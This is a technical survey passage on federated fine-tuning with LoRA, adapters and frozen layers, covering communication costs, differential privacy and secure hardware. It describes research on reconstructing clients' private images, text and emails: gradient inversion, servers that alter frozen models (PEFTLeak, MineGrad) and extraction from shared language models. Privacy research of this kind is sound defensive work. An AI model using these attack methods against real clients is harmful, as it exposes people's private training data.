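DAGER and its successors reconstruct text from the gradients of a few of a transformer's matrices. Clients that fine-tune a large model together often send even less, only the updates to a few thin matrices attached to a frozen model. They do this to reduce traffic, but several researchers have also presented it as a way to protect the data.

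### Adapters and LoRA

An adapter is a small network inserted into a frozen pretrained model. Its first layer reduces each token's vector from D numbers to r, an activation function follows, and its second layer expands the vector back to D. With D = 768 and r = 64, one adapter has about 99,000 parameters. Designers usually place one after each attention block and another after each feed-forward block.

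LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

A has r rows and one column per input, and B has one row per output and r columns, where r is the rank. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model at first behaves exactly like the pretrained one. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 6,144 weights each, or 12,288 together, which is 48 times fewer.

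A federated round with LoRA, often called FedLoRA, runs like this:

1. Before training starts, the server sends every client the frozen model, once.
2. In each round it sends the current A and B for every adapted matrix.
3. Each client trains A and B on its own data and returns them.
4. The server averages the clients' copies of A, separately averages their copies of B, and starts the next round.

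Designers usually apply LoRA only to the query and value matrices. RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, has 48 of these, and rank-8 LoRA on them trains about 786,000 parameters. This shrinks each upload from about 1.4 GB to 3 MB. Computation falls much less than upload size, as in FedPart's partial rounds.

### Why averaging the factors is not averaging the updates

The goal is to average the clients' changes BA, but the server averages B and A separately. Suppose one client ends a round with the column B = (1, 0) and the row A = (1, 0), and another with B = (0, 1) and A = (0, 1). The first client's product has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the second's has (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the average change has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Averaging the factors gives B = (0.5, 0.5) and A = (0.5, 0.5), whose product has 0.25 in all four entries. The first input now affects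 the second output, which it did in neither client's model.

For any number of clients, with bars for averages,

average of BₖAₖ = B̄Ā + average of (Bₖ − B̄)(Aₖ − Ā).

The last term is the error. It is small after a few local steps, because clients start each round from the same A and B, and it grows as their copies of both matrices diverge.

The term vanishes if all clients hold the same A. FFA-LoRA therefore freezes A at its random starting values and trains only B, which also halves the message size. Freezing A limits the changes that LoRA can represent. For example, if A is the row (1, 0), no choice of B can make the change respond to the second input. LoRA-FAIR instead trains both factors, and its server corrects the averaged factors.

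Clients with different amounts of memory may use different ranks, so their factors have different shapes. The server can pad the smaller factors with zeros before averaging, but this shrinks the contribution of higher-rank clients too much. If only one of two clients has a second component, averaging halves that component in both B and A, so their product contains a quarter of it instead of the correct half. FLoRA avoids this by placing the clients' B matrices side by side and their A matrices on top of one another. The product of these stacks, divided by the number of clients, is exactly the average change. However, the stacks grow with the number of clients, and with 48 clients at rank 8 they hold as many numbers as the full 768 × 768 matrix.

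### Accuracy and traffic

Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos (2026) report the newest comparison in *FedLoVA*, where they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with three clients and rank 8. Their method, FedLoVA, trains LoRA pairs on the query and value matrices but sends only the value pairs, keeping the query pairs personal, like a FedRep client's head. For comparison, they built FedLoQA, which sends the query pairs and keeps the value pairs personal. FedSA-LoRA, an earlier method, sends A and keeps B personal.

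The table shows percentage accuracy on five language-understanding tests, on product reviews where each client held reviews in a different language, and on school mathematics problems, where the model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The last column shows how many million numbers were sent before the model reached 87% on MNLI, one of the five tests.

| Method | What the client sends | Five tests, average | Reviews | Mathematics | Sent to reach 87% |
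|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLoRA | All A and B | 87.7 | 68.9 | 43.6 | 215 |
| LoRA-FAIR | All A and B | 87.7 | 69.1 | – | 412 |
| FFA-LoRA | B; A is frozen | 87.1 | 69.6 | 45.0 | 185 |
| FedSA-LoRA | A; B is personal | 86.8 | 68.6 | 44.0 | 130 |
| FedLoQA | Query pairs | 86.9 | 67.8 | 38.7 | 185 |
| FedLoVA | Value pairs | 88.1 | 70.2 | 45.8 | 68 |

FedLoVA was only 0.4 points more accurate than FedLoRA on average, while both methods' results on single tests varied by up to 1.5 points between random seeds. Its saving in traffic is more convincing, and when Khazaei and colleagues gave the methods equal traffic, its lead over FedLoRA grew to 1.4 points. They report up to 7.8 times less communication than existing methods, but that figure comes from the comparison with their own FedLoQA. Against earlier methods the largest ratio was 6.9, and on one test FedSA-LoRA needed only 1.1 times as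 much communication as FedLoVA.

LoRA-FAIR's correction gave almost no improvement over plain FedLoRA on the five tests, where clients took only ten local steps per round. Averaging the factors separately therefore probably did little harm in those tests.

Khazaei and colleagues chose the value matrices because training them converges faster. LoRA on the value matrices alone reached a target accuracy in 3.3 times fewer rounds than LoRA on the query matrices alone in one test, and 2.4 times fewer in another. For fixed attention weights, a layer's output is linear in its value matrix, so averaging value matrices averages the outputs. This does not hold for query matrices, because queries pass through a softmax. However, the argument applies to whole value matrices, and FedLoVA averages their two LoRA factors separately.

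*A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (Franklin, 2026) compares methods by the bytes sent in both directions rather than by the usual parameter count. Franklin's protocol trains both LoRA factors, then freezes one when improvement in the training loss slows. It used 40.5% less traffic than FLoRA, and its loss on unseen instructions was 0.0063 higher. Its loss was 0.0182 lower than that of FFA-LoRA, which freezes one factor from the start, and this gap was more than twenty times the largest variation between seeds. Freezing a factor from the start therefore seems to raise the loss more than freezing it late.

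Training only a new head requires even less communication, but it can reduce accuracy far more. *Exploring Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning to Enable Foundation Models in Federated Learning* reports 2022 experiments with an 86-million-parameter image transformer and eight clients. Full fine-tuning required 2.56 GB of communication per round and head-only training required 2.44 MB, but head-only training was 11 to 19 points less accurate.

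### The claim that small updates protect the data

The same 2022 study argued that fine-tuning few parameters adds no privacy risk beyond that of federated learning itself, and indirectly helps privacy by freeing memory for larger batches. *When Federated Learning Meets Pre-trained Language Models' Parameter-Efficient Tuning Methods* (2022) went further and concluded that reconstructing text from so few parameters is intractable. It tested its framework, FedPETuning, with the original gradient-matching attack of Zhu and colleagues, which recovered much less text from the small updates than from full fine-tuning. Adapters leaked the most among the small-update methods. The attack recovered less text from every method as batches grew.

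The test is weak evidence for that conclusion. The attack was already three years old, and a failed search proves little. LoRA does shrink the gradient, but what remains is far from empty. Let G be the gradient that the full matrix W would have, which is the sum of e xᵀ over all tokens, where x is a token's input and e its output error. The clients send

gradient for B = G Aᵀ, the sum of e (Ax)ᵀ,
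gradient for A = BᵀG, the sum of (Bᵀe) xᵀ.

The gradient for A contains the inputs themselves, while the gradient for B contains each input only as Ax, a summary of r numbers. For one token with x = (3, 1, 2) and e = (0.5, −1), and a rank-1 pair with B = (1, 0), the gradient for A is 0.5 × (3, 1, 2) = (1.5, 0.5, 1), which is the complete input at half size.

When a batch has many tokens, A's gradient holds only r different mixtures of their inputs, where r is the rank. DAGER can therefore test words against it only if the batch has no more than r tokens. At rank 8, most sentences are too long. At the first step, B is zero, so A's gradient is also zero. FFA-LoRA clients never send a gradient for A, which should give an attacker less information.

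In 2025, Guo and colleagues built a gradient inversion attack on LoRA for image models. They adjusted the weights of an image generator until its pictures produced the observed LoRA gradients, and penalised misaligned patches, the squares that image transformers cut each picture into and treat as tokens. They tested the attack on 64 pictures from each dataset. It did fairly well on small pictures, including CIFAR images and faces, but failed on ImageNet photographs at their usual size. Smaller pretrained models leaked less, perhaps because they have fewer LoRA parameters.

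### A server that chooses the positional embeddings

In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) investigated why such attacks fail. They found that reconstructions often had the right patches in the wrong places, because quite different arrangements gave nearly the same LoRA gradient. A transformer gets a patch's position only from the positional embeddings, which stay frozen under LoRA, so the server receives no update for them.

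Their server therefore specifies a slightly different network, with trainable positional embeddings added to the tokens before every layer. The gradient for each position's embedding is the error that flows back to that position, whereas LoRA's gradients sum contributions from all patches. For CIFAR images cut into 4 × 4 patches, the embeddings add about 300,000 parameters, compared with 3.5 million for LoRA at the rank of 128 they used.

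The table gives the PSNR in decibels that GIAS, an earlier attack that uses a pretrained image generator, reached against a small vision transformer. The attacker knew the labels. Each row is for one step on one picture unless otherwise noted.

| Test | Frozen positional embeddings | Prescribed trainable embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, main setting | 15.77 | 25.91 |
| CIFAR-10, usual LoRA start with B = 0 | 13.48 | 23.47 |
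| CIFAR-10, model pretrained on CIFAR instead of ImageNet | 15.08 | 17.67 |
| Faces, 128 × 128 pixels | 11.71 | 19.54 |
| Cars, 64 × 64 pixels | 9.04 | 20.78 |
| CIFAR-10, batch of 4 | 12.10 | 20.97 |
| Faces, 64 × 64 pixels, batch of 32 | 10.63 | 11.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 pictures, 8 local steps | 10.79 | 13.58 |
| CIFAR-10, secure aggregation, 4 clients with batches of 4 | 11.08 | 13.52 |

The prescribed embeddings reduce the typical pixel error from about 16% of the brightness range (15.77 dB) to about 5% (25.91 dB), making faces and car models identifiable in the reconstructed images.

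Several conditions favour the attack. In the main setting, both LoRA factors are initialised randomly, so A's gradient carries information from the first step. With the usual initialisation, the attack does about 2.3 dB worse. Rank 128 is also high, since practical ranks mostly lie between 1 and 64. However, Badiya and colleagues still gained 10.67 dB from the embeddings at rank 16. The gain depends heavily on the pretrained model and nearly disappears with batches of 32.

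Local training steps protect more. After eight steps on 16 pictures, the attack on the modified network scored 13.58 dB, while an older attack without a generator scored 14.02 dB on the standard network. So the embeddings did not help the server recover more than the little it already could. However, none of these runs used Ghosh and Bhattacharya's multi-step attack.

Badiya and colleagues describe their server as honest-but-curious, arguing that the server always chooses the architecture, announces the embeddings openly, and does not change the clients' training procedure. They also argue that clients benefit, since accuracy rose from 97.7% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.4% to 85.0% on cars, but gains that small are close to the variation between runs.

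This server adds the embeddings so that updates reveal more, which makes it malicious by the usual definition. The change is harder to object to because it is made openly and accuracy remains good, but it can still do harm. The case is less clear than with a deliberately broken model, because other researchers have proposed layer-wise positional embeddings simply to improve accuracy. An operator could adopt them in good faith, and someone with access to the stored updates could exploit them later without breaking any rule. A client can avoid this by insisting on the standard network, at a loss of about half a percentage point of accuracy.

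The left-hand column is the fairer measure of a server that does not modify the standard network. With one image, one step and a high rank, the attack reached no more than about 16 dB. Against such a server, LoRA seems to give images some real protection from current attacks.

### A server that alters the frozen model

The protection is much weaker if the server can change the weights it distributes. *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, 2025) presents PEFTLeak, an attack on adapters in vision transformers. The attack recovers an image patch by dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient, which works only if no other patch activates that neuron. The server therefore distributes a frozen model that passes each patch to the adapters almost unchanged, and adapters whose neurons each respond to few patches. Because an adapter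 has few neurons, the attack spreads the patches over the adapters in all layers.

To carry out the attack, the server needs to control the pretrained model once, before training, and the adapters in every round. It also needs public pictures similar to the clients' to predict how the patches will be distributed. With adapters of width 64, the attack recovered 110 of the 128 patches in a batch of 32 CIFAR-100 pictures, and 72.6% of the patches in a batch of 128 pictures.

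*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) is the counterpart for LoRA, where no activation function follows the thin matrices and the division doesn't work. It instead alters the frozen model and the LoRA factors so that one token dominates each column of a factor's gradient. A matrix of rank r then reveals r tokens, and different layers reveal tokens from different positions. At rank 4, using four layers, the attack recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly from RoBERTa and the smaller BERT, with a ROUGE-L of 1.0, and scored 0.91 to 0.94 on the large BERT. It also worked on GPT-2 and, with lower fidelity, on small images.

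Both attacks weaken in a similar way as batches grow. The table shows the percentage of the data recovered, with ImageNet photographs and adapters of width 64 in the first row, and Yahoo Answers questions and rank-4 LoRA in the second.

| Batch size | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTLeak, image patches | 90.0 | 84.7 | 73.2 | 62.6 |
| MineGrad, tokens | 99.7 | 89.4 | 64.9 | 45.9 |

The results in both rows need qualification. A batch of 64 ImageNet photographs has 12,544 patches, and 62.6% of them is about 7,850. A 12-layer transformer with two adapters of width 64 per layer has only 1,536 adapter neurons, each of which can reveal one patch. The larger batches therefore probably took several rounds, or the percentages cover only some of the positions. For MineGrad, the server finds which words occur at each position in the batch, but this does not reveal which words belong to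 the same text. Recovering half the tokens of 64 questions is therefore far from recovering 32 readable questions.

### Rank, noise and detection

A smaller rank protects a single layer in a single round, but an attacker can get around this by using several layers or rounds. MineGrad did as well at rank 2 with several layers as at rank 16 with one. PEFTLeak, with adapters of width 8, recovered one patch of a picture in the first round and the whole picture after five, because the server can target different patches each time. This requires the client to train on the same picture in every round, as clients usually do.

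Secure aggregation did not stop MineGrad either. The server can send altered factors to its target and send all other clients factors that make their gradients vanish, so the sum contains only the target's update. With 100 clients, the attack still recovered every token of 16-token texts and 80% of the tokens of 32-token texts. It also worked after 99% of the gradient entries were removed.

Sami, Sen and Güler found that noise with a standard deviation of 1 hardly affected the attack, presumably because the altered weights make the gradients very large, while clipping to 1 defeated it. Clipping a whole gradient only rescales it, and the server could scale it back up, so the attack must have failed because the entries were clipped one by one or because noise was added along with the clipping. Differential privacy clips gradients before adding noise, so they can't be large enough to make the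 noise negligible. In the experiments of Badiya and colleagues, noise alone was enough to disrupt reconstruction. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the structural similarity between the reconstruction and the original (1 for identical pictures) fell from 0.79 to 0.31.

Sami, Sen and Güler think clients often would not notice an altered model, since people download pretrained models without verifying them and phones train at night with nobody watching the loss. But a model that merely passes its inputs along can barely perform its task. When Badiya and colleagues ran PEFTLeak through full federated training, the attack and the model's accuracy both collapsed as the clients' training changed the altered weights. A server could sustain the attack by sending newly altered adapters each round, but accuracy would stay poor.

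Frozen weights also make the model easier to check than in ordinary federated learning. Under LoRA, more than 99% of the model should be identical to the published version in every round, so a client can compare the two once, before training. If the server supplies its own unpublished model, the client can't make this comparison, but it can first try the model on a few public examples. A model built to carry tokens unchanged should fail at once. Neither check would catch the embeddings of Badiya and colleagues, which come with a model that works well.

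### What other clients can extract from the shared model

The attacks described so far need one client's update. But every participant receives the averaged model, and a language model can repeat text from its training data. In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether federated averaging prevents this by keeping only what the clients have in common, as is sometimes thought. Four clients trained all the weights of Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters for 60 rounds, mainly on the Enron emails, using each email only once. One client then tried to extract the others' emails.

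In the first test, the attacker gave the model no prompt and let it write 30 texts per round. After training, about a tenth of the texts were more than 90% similar to a training email. Each text was scored against its closest match in the whole training set, so short or formulaic emails can raise the score.

The second test prompted the model to complete a training email from its first 80%. The table shows how often the completion was nearly perfect, meaning a ROUGE-L above 0.95.

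| Rounds | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 21–30 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 51–60 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Recovering one or two emails in a hundred is a low rate, and the attacker needs most of each email beforehand. But that rate is serious for a large archive, and the missing part can be the sensitive one. Guo, Liu and colleagues manually checked the best 30% of completions for names, dates, telephone numbers, email addresses and web links. The 8-billion-parameter model had correctly reproduced 14 of 84 such details after three rounds and 44 of 118 after 60.

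A participant also sees how the model changes. Guo, Liu and colleagues compared the word probabilities of two successive global models and favoured words whose probability had just risen, which increased leakage from the 8-billion-parameter model by 13.4% in the second test. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the attack uses only the average that every client must receive. In a federation of two clients that contribute equally, either can subtract its own contribution from the average to get the other's exact update, which puts it in the position of the server. With three clients, as in most of Khazaei and colleagues' tests, a client can get the average of the other two clients' updates.

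LoRA reduced this leakage partly because the models learned less. At rank 32, the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters repeated little of the emails, but their training loss also stayed high. The 13-billion-parameter model leaked markedly more right after training began, and the 8-billion-parameter model did so later. Differential privacy and a penalty for moving away from the starting model also reduced leakage but worsened the fit. Guo, Liu and colleagues also tested a version of Llama trained to refuse harmful requests. It repeated less of the training text than the ordinary version but still leaked, especially when the attacker compared successive models.

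## Freezing layers to reduce the cost of differential privacy: FedPT

Differential privacy limits what anyone who receives a noisy result can learn from it, whatever attack they use, but the noise can badly degrade a large model. The total amount of noise grows with the number of parameters that clients train and release, so freezing parameters should reduce this damage. Sidahmed, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Efficient and Private Federated Learning with Partially Trainable Networks* using FedPT, a method they also designed to reduce communication.

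### Frozen layers that clients regenerate from a seed

Unlike LoRA, which freezes a pretrained model, FedPT starts from random weights and leaves some layers at those values throughout training. A short number called the seed determines these values, so the server sends clients only the seed and the layers being trained. Each client regenerates the frozen layers from the seed, trains the other layers, and returns only the changes to them.

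This saves download as well as upload. Most phones join a large federation once at most, so downloading the frozen layers "only once" would save them nothing. Sidahmed and colleagues cite estimates of 0.75 MB per second for a phone's downloads and 0.25 MB per second for its uploads. At those speeds, a full 18-layer ResNet takes a minute to download and three minutes to upload. The smallest version in the table below, at about 1 MB, takes roughly one second to download and four seconds to upload.

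The FedPT paper tested a small convolutional network on characters from 3,400 writers (EMNIST), an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 images split unevenly among 500 clients, and a three-layer transformer that predicts the next word for 342,477 Stack Overflow users.

| Model | Frozen part | Weights trained, % | Cut in traffic | Accuracy, % | Accuracy with all weights trained, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
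| Characters | Large fully connected layer | 5.0 | 20-fold | 83.8 | 85.5 |
| Pictures | Largest block of convolutions | 26.3 | 3.8-fold | 83.6 | 83.7 |
| Pictures | Two blocks | 8.1 | 12.4-fold | 82.8 | 83.7 |
| Pictures | All four blocks | 2.2 | 46.3-fold | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| Next word | One feed-forward matrix | 91.3 | 1.1-fold | 24.1 | 24.5 |
| Next word | Three feed-forward matrices | 73.8 | 1.4-fold | 23.2 | 24.5 |

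Freezing three quarters of the picture model's trainable weights barely reduced its accuracy, but freezing a quarter of the word model's weights lowered its accuracy by more than a point. In simulations on desktop processors, freezing all four blocks of the picture model cut training time per round from 20.5 to 16.2 seconds and peak memory by a tenth. The other two models hardly got faster.

Freezing layers at their random initial values works only in some parts of a network. Sidahmed and colleagues always train the normalisation layers because freezing them noticeably hurt the ResNet's performance, and Gupta and colleagues had found that a GPT-2 with frozen random word embeddings barely learned. In FedPT, Sidahmed and colleagues choose which layers to freeze by trial and error. They freeze the largest block first, then freeze more if accuracy holds or try a smaller block if it drops.

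### Why the noise grows with the square root of the parameter count

A clipped update is a list of d numbers with length C at most, and each entry gets noise of standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. The squared length of the noise is on average the sum of d terms of size σ²C², so

length of the noise ≈ σC√d.

The limit on the signal does not depend on d, but the noise gets longer with every parameter.

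The BERT model that Li, Xu and Dras attacked through a single matrix has 109,483,778 parameters, and one query matrix has 589,824. With σ = C = 1, noise on the whole model has length 10,463, and noise on the one matrix has length 768, about 13.6 times less. If 1,000 clients all sent the same clipped update, their sum would have length 1,000, which is longer than the noise on the matrix but less than a tenth as long as the noise on the whole model.

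Changing d does not change ε. Adding or removing one client can change the sum by a vector of length at most C, and only the noise along that vector's direction hides the change. This noise has standard deviation σC, however many parameters are trained. A partly frozen model and a fully trained one therefore have the same ε if σ, the number of rounds and the participation are the same. Without noise, ε is infinite for both. Freezing can make the model more accurate at a given ε.

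The length of the noise somewhat overstates the harm it does. After a step of size η, random noise raises the loss on average by about

½ η²σ²C² × (the sum of the loss's curvature along each trained weight).

Freezing a weight removes its term from the sum. Freezing weights that barely affect the loss therefore shortens the noise without helping much.

Freezing also reduces how much clipping shrinks the updates to the trained layers. Suppose a client's update has length 3 in one layer and length 4 in the rest of the network, so its total length is 5. Clipping the whole update to length 1 shrinks that layer's part to 0.6. If the rest of the network is frozen, clipping shrinks the layer's update only to 1, so it is larger relative to the same noise.

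### FedPT with noise

Sidahmed and colleagues tested FedPT with differential privacy on next-word prediction, with 100 clients in each of 1,600 rounds. They clipped each client's whole update to a length of at most 0.3. They trained with DP-FTRL, whose privacy guarantee does not require the server to pick clients at random, which is hard to do with phones. The table gives accuracy in per cent at five of the noise levels they tried.

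| Noise multiplier | ε, both models | All weights trained | Partly frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 23.22 | 22.44 |
| 1.13 | 18.71 | 19.67 | 19.58 |
| 4.03 | 4.19 | 17.28 | 17.03 |
| 6.21 | 2.60 | 16.24 | 16.28 |
| 8.83 | 1.77 | 14.60 | 15.01 |

The partly frozen model starts 0.8 points behind and pulls ahead only at the two highest noise levels, by 0.04 and 0.41 points. Each private setting was run only once, and in the tests without privacy, accuracy on this task varied by about 0.2 points between random seeds. The trend fits the theory, but the lead could be due to chance.

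Freezing was unlikely to bring a large gain in the traffic tests, because the partly frozen transformers still trained at least 73.8% of their weights. Since √0.738 is 0.86, freezing shortened the noise vector by at most 14%. The strongest privacy guarantee in the table, ε = 1.77, is also modest, since it allows an attacker who starts from even odds on whether someone took part to be right up to 85% of the time.

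### A small head on a frozen pretrained model

A much larger cut requires a model that can stay almost entirely frozen. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya, 2025) trains only a small head on a frozen pretrained network. This reduces the number of trained parameters, d, by about four orders of magnitude, which makes the noise vector about 100 times shorter. The private head kept 85% of its non-private accuracy on images and 81% on text, while a network trained privately from scratch did no better than guessing. Each institution adds its own noise before sending its update, and the privacy guarantee covers its entire dataset.

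*Federated Differentially Private Optimization via Low-Rank Preconditioning* (2026) uses the same set-up. For CIFAR-10, it trains a linear head on 768 features from a frozen image transformer. With ten classes, the head has 7,680 weights and the transformer has about 86 million, so the noise vector for the head is about 106 times shorter than one for the transformer. For CIFAR-100, the head has 76,800 weights and its noise vector is about 33 times shorter. The method also gives the server a private estimate of how the features vary together, which improves each step. It matched the accuracy of an earlier method of this kind while sending much less data.

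In head-only training, the frozen weights add no privacy loss only if they were pretrained on public data. Head-only training is also weaker under a domain shift, as when chest X-ray models trained on adults were applied to children.

For private LoRA, *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) instead freezes the classification head. The head is small, but noise in it affects every prediction, and the language models in the paper already had well-trained heads. Parameter count is so a poor guide to which layers to freeze when a small layer has a large effect on the loss.

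### Joint differential privacy for personal models

Ordinary differential privacy requires adding noise even to personal parameters, which seems wasteful because they never reach the server or the other clients. The whole output of training must be nearly the same with or without a given client's data, and that output includes the client's own model, which is supposed to depend on the data.

Jain, Rush and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Model Personalization*, therefore use joint differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two collections of clients' data that differ only in the data of client i, and let M₋ᵢ be everything that training gives to the clients other than i. For every i and every set E of possible outputs,

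P[M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Even if all the other clients pool their data and their personal models, they learn little about client i.

A simple way to achieve this is the billboard model. The server publishes a differentially private result, here the noisy shared layers, and each client combines it with its own data in private. The personal layers influence the shared update, but clipping limits the length of whatever the client sends, and the noise covers all of it. Fitting a personal head to the published layers uses no additional privacy budget, and neither does rebuilding the head each time, as in the Federated Reconstruction of Singhal and colleagues.

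The guarantee holds only while clients don't share their personal parameters. If a hospital that joins later receives the average of the others' normalisation scales, as proposed in FedBN, those scales need noise too. The guarantee also doesn't protect clients from the server. In the algorithm from *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (Bietti, Wei and colleagues, 2022), clients clip their shared gradients and the server adds the noise, so the server sees each gradient without noise. Clients therefore have to trust the server or use secure aggregation.

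### When cooperation is worth its noise

A client that trains alone needs no noise and has perfect privacy, so private federated learning has to beat it. Bietti and colleagues study a model in which each user's weights are the sum of a shared part and a personal part. A setting α controls how fast the shared part learns relative to the personal part. The error that privacy adds is proportional to

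√(α · d · log(1/δ)) / (Nε),

where N is the number of users and d the number of shared parameters. It has the same √d as the noise, and more users reduce it, but more data per user does not. Even if all users are identical, working alone therefore becomes better once each has enough examples. Their bound puts that point at around

N(N − 1)σ²ε² / (d · G² · log(1/δ))

examples per user, where G limits the length of a gradient and σ² here is the gradient's variance. With 1,000 users, 1,000 shared parameters, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁴ and σ = G, this gives about 108 examples, ignoring constants. With 10,000 users it gives almost 11,000. Large federations can thus afford much more sharing.

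Without noise, a mix of shared and personal learning worked best on Stack Overflow posts from 500 users. At useful privacy levels, the best mix was mostly personal. On handwritten digits, purely personal learning did badly, and a small shared part still improved the trade-off.

### Private versions of FedRep

FedRep's division into a shared body and personal heads fits the billboard model directly. *Share Your Representation Only* (Shen, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) presents a private version called CENTAUR. Clients train as in FedRep, and the server clips each client's update to the shared body and adds noise to the sum.

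Keeping the head on the clients barely reduces the noise. Even with 1,000 classes, the head holds only about 4% of the parameters of an 18-layer ResNet, so leaving it out shortens the noise vector by only 2%. Shen and colleagues give a better reason to keep the head local. When clients need different heads, their gradients stay large even at the best shared model, and clipping them to a small bound distorts the average throughout training. If the same features suit every client and each keeps its own head, the body's gradients shrink as training converges, so the server can use a small clipping bound and add less noise.

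The table gives accuracy in per cent at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, except for clients training alone, who add no noise. PPSGD is the method of Bietti and colleagues, and private FedAvg ends with each client tuning its own head.

| Data | Clients | Classes per client | Alone | Private FedAvg | PPSGD | CENTAUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 5 | 50.0 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 53.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 2 | 74.1 | 57.0 | 71.5 | 76.2 |
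| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 5 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 44.6 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 5 | 39.2 | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.5 |
| EMNIST | 1,000 | 5 | 93.5 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| EMNIST | 2,000 | 5 | 90.7 | 86.9 | 89.0 | 92.8 |

Only CENTAUR beat clients training alone in every row, by 0.7 to 5.3 points. PPSGD splits the model the same way but takes one step per round on each part. Extra local steps don't weaken a privacy guarantee that covers whole clients, because each client still releases one clipped update per round, so CENTAUR does more training per noisy message. The networks were small, which keeps the norm of the added noise small, and CENTAUR might not keep its lead with larger ones.

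The theory for linear models improved similarly. Jain and colleagues prove that, with d inputs and k shared features, private training finds the features if the number of users is of the order k^2.5 · d^1.5/ε. Without privacy, about dk users would be enough. Shen and colleagues reduce the dependence on d from d^1.5 to d, which at d = 1,000 means about 32 times fewer users. *Private Model Personalization Revisited* (Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily, 2025) allows noisy labels and inputs that are not normally distributed, and shrinks the part of Jain and colleagues' error that comes from privacy by a factor of about dk.

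All three also add noise to the step that finds a starting point, which the original FedRep left unprotected.

### Setting the noise layer by layer

Freezing gives some layers no noise and the others all of it, but a designer can also divide the noise more finely. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection*, clip each layer i to its own bound sᵢ and add noise with standard deviation σᵢ. The whole update has the same guarantee as ordinary noise with multiplier σ* if

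Σᵢ sᵢ²/σᵢ² ≤ 1/σ*².

Each layer's term is its share of a fixed privacy budget. A frozen layer releases nothing, so it leaves more of the budget for the others. The signal-to-noise ratio of a layer with dᵢ weights is sᵢ²/(dᵢσᵢ²), so the same share of the budget gives a higher ratio in a small layer than in a large one. Suppose a network has one layer of 100 weights and one of 10,000, with both bounds and σ* equal to 1.

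| Rule for sharing the budget | Small layer's share | Ratio in the small layer | Ratio in the large layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 1/200 | 1/20,000 |
| In proportion to size | 1% | 1/10,100 | 1/10,100 |
| In proportion to the square root of size | 9% | 1/1,100 | 1/11,000 |
| Everything to the small layer | 100% | 1/100 | Frozen |

Tan and colleagues recommend the square-root rule as a compromise and report that it beat the older rules in both centralised and federated training. The rule in the last row maximises the total signal-to-noise ratio by putting infinite noise on the large layer. They call this solution degenerate for that reason, but it amounts to freezing the layer, which is sensible if the layer is already good.

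Some systems still split ε equally among the layers. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) does this in each round and adds noise to each layer in inverse proportion to its share. With ten layers, each gets a tenth of the ε and ten times the noise it would have with all of it. Freezing five layers would halve the noise in the other five if the clipping bounds stayed the same.

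In *LaDP-FL*, Li, Gui and colleagues (2026) set the noise for each layer according to its weights after local training. A client adds no noise to layers whose weights are small overall. In the other layers, it adds more noise the more closely the layer resembles the same layer in the global model. With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, they report 90.1% accuracy at ε = 0.5, compared with 70.6% for uniform noise and 88.4% for the best competing method.

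The privacy guarantee behind these figures has serious gaps, because any layer that LaDP-FL exempts from noise has no differential privacy. A frozen layer needs no noise because it has no update, but an exempted layer has trained on the client's data, and the client sends the exact result. Li and colleagues argue that layers with small weights are hard to exploit, but attacks on updates use the change in the weights, which can be informative even when the weights are small.

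The experiments also appear to use less noise than the theorem requires. With the paper's learning rate of 0.1, two local passes, clipping bound of 20 and δ = 0.02, the theorem's formula gives a noise standard deviation of at least 24 on every weight of a protected layer at ε = 0.5. Averaging over the ten clients in a round reduces this to about 8. Most weights in such a network are far below 1, so a model with that much noise could not reach 90% accuracy.

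The theorem covers one round, and each client takes part in about 40 of the 400. Simply adding ε and δ over those 40 rounds gives ε = 20 and δ = 0.8. Even the single-round δ of 0.02 is high, since a procedure that published each record unprotected with probability 0.02 would satisfy it.

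## Hiding selected layers with encryption or secure hardware

Noise reduces accuracy because it changes the numbers that clients send. Secure hardware and encryption hide the numbers without changing them, but secure hardware has little memory and encryption makes messages many times larger. Several systems therefore hide one layer at a time, or only the parameters that seem to leak the most information.

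### PPFL: one layer at a time in a protected area

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. The rest of the device, including its operating system, cannot read the data inside it or change the code that runs there. Many phones have Arm's TrustZone, and many servers have Intel's SGX. Code runs inside at almost full speed, but designers keep the area small because a larger one gives attackers more to target. *PPFL* (Mo, Haddadi and colleagues, 2021) cites sizes of 128 MB for SGX and 16 MiB for the TrustZone board used to test its clients. The weights of an 18-layer ResNet alone take up 45 MB, which is too much to fit in the protected area of that board at once.

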